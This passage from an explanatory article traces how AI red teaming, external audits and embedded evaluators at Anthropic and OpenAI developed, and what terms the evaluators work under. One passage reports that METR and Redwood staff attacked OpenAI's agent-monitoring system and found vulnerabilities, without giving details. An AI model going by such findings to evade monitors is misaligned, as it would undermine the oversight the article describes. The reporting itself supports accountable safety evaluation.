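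To make the exercises more useful, Feffer and colleagues suggest questions that organisers should answer, including how much risk is acceptable, who is responsible for fixing a problem and how anyone will check that the fix works.

Professional red teamers reply that red teaming finds things other methods miss. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Microsoft, distinguishes red teaming from safety benchmarks. A benchmark can measure only the kinds of failure its designers thought of, and would probably have missed what White found with tools.

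More recent evidence comes from METR, formerly the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team. In October 2026 it reported on a test of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new vulnerabilities.

The critics and the practitioners mostly agree about red teaming. Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society, who is sceptical of relying on it, told IEEE Spectrum that it can find and help fix vulnerabilities when people do it well. The Microsoft team doesn't claim the work is ever finished. The critics object to treating a completed exercise as proof that a product is safe.

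### Independent audits

Labenz wanted people outside the company to test models before release, and he had asked for something similar in his report to OpenAI. He wanted this because, when he tested GPT-4, the people whose project he was criticising judged his findings and decided how long he could stay on as a tester.

Unlike red teaming, an audit checks a system against a standard, and in 2022 Labenz couldn't find out whether OpenAI had such a standard. Feffer and colleagues also cite an older warning that red teaming "is not an audit", because people who think they are being audited may share less about their system's weaknesses. A developer might reasonably want both, done by different people.

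Outside testing remained informal for some time. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it had tried out some evaluation procedures with OpenAI and Anthropic but had no formal arrangements or guaranteed access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists one evaluation in March 2023, of GPT-4 and Claude, and no others until GPT-4o in August 2024. In a discussion of *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, someone from SecureBio, a non-profit working on biological risks, wrote that SecureBio would like to test models before release. Without a government mandate, it depended on each company to arrange this.

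Governments then became involved, but as OpenAI's partners. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes OpenAI's voluntary agreements with the US and UK government institutes that test AI. In a survey answer published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named both institutes, METR and two other outside groups among the testers of its o3 model, and said assessors received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. This was an improvement on the testing of GPT-4, when ARC never had access to the final version, although some o3 testers may have had less than a week.

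In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required yearly outside audits. The state's 2025 law requires large developers to describe what part outside evaluators played, but doesn't require them to hire any. Jeremy Kahn reports that by September 2026 Pachocki himself wanted the companies' safety frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors helping to enforce them.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much evaluators still depended on goodwill. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the two groups stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting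 evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. Labenz had kept quiet about his fraud prompt for a similar reason.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company and give them access similar to an employee's. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The White House accord signed later that month also included independent evaluation, but it is voluntary and doesn't specify how the reviews should work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains the reasoning behind Amodei's pledge. A company can't publish everything about its safety work, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but it can show the evidence to outsiders who then publish their conclusions.

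In its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), AI Evaluator Forum asks for full editorial control and for several evaluation organisations at each company. It also says that evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, or accept payment that depends on their findings.

The companies were less keen on some of this in private. Two people told Reuters that on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic's position seemed to have softened by 8 October. Both companies disputed at least part of that description. Anthropic said the evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. Trade secrets make this difficult, because a reader may need details of how a company trained a model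 to judge the risk.

A week later Anthropic announced its agreement with METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

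| | GPT-4 red team | Red Teaming Network | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Mostly 10 to 40 hours each | As little as 5 hours a year | Six staff with office space |
| Pay | About $100 an hour for most of those interviewed | Paid by OpenAI | None accepted |
| Access | Unfinished versions of the model | Depends on the project | Most systems its risk teams use |
| Publication | Specifics usually confidential | Usually confidential | Own findings, with narrow redactions |

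These are clearly the best terms in the table, but other evaluators working with Anthropic have weaker ones. SecureBio now has some of the access it once wished for and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's latest risk report, but it needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic's first named evaluator was Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and Tom's Guide points out that Accenture also runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work. The business relationship is hard to reconcile with the evaluators' open letter.

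OpenAI's four assessments, announced in November, are more limited. Mowshowitz writes that the assessors can't read the company's Slack and that METR's work covers misbehaviour in a single large training run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

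Talking to outside evaluators may also carry risks for OpenAI's staff. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to working with outside evaluators. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and if so, evaluators can learn little from them.

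Outside testers have some protection of their own, but it covers a different problem. OpenAI promises a "safe harbor" to people who look for security vulnerabilities under its guidelines. In 2024 a group of researchers led by Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked AI companies to extend such promises to safety research in general, and not to sue or ban people for testing models in good faith. Neither the promise nor the proposal would have helped Labenz much, since OpenAI didn't threaten to sue him but could end his access whenever it liked. The evaluators' open letter comes closer to addressing his situation, since according to Reuters it also calls for protection from retaliation.

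Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even well-protected evaluators may change little if nobody has to act on what they find. Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's four pilots checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. The closest is a planned follow-up to the six-week pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 and learn how evaluation results affect OpenAI's decisions to release models, which is much of what Labenz was trying to find out in October 2022.
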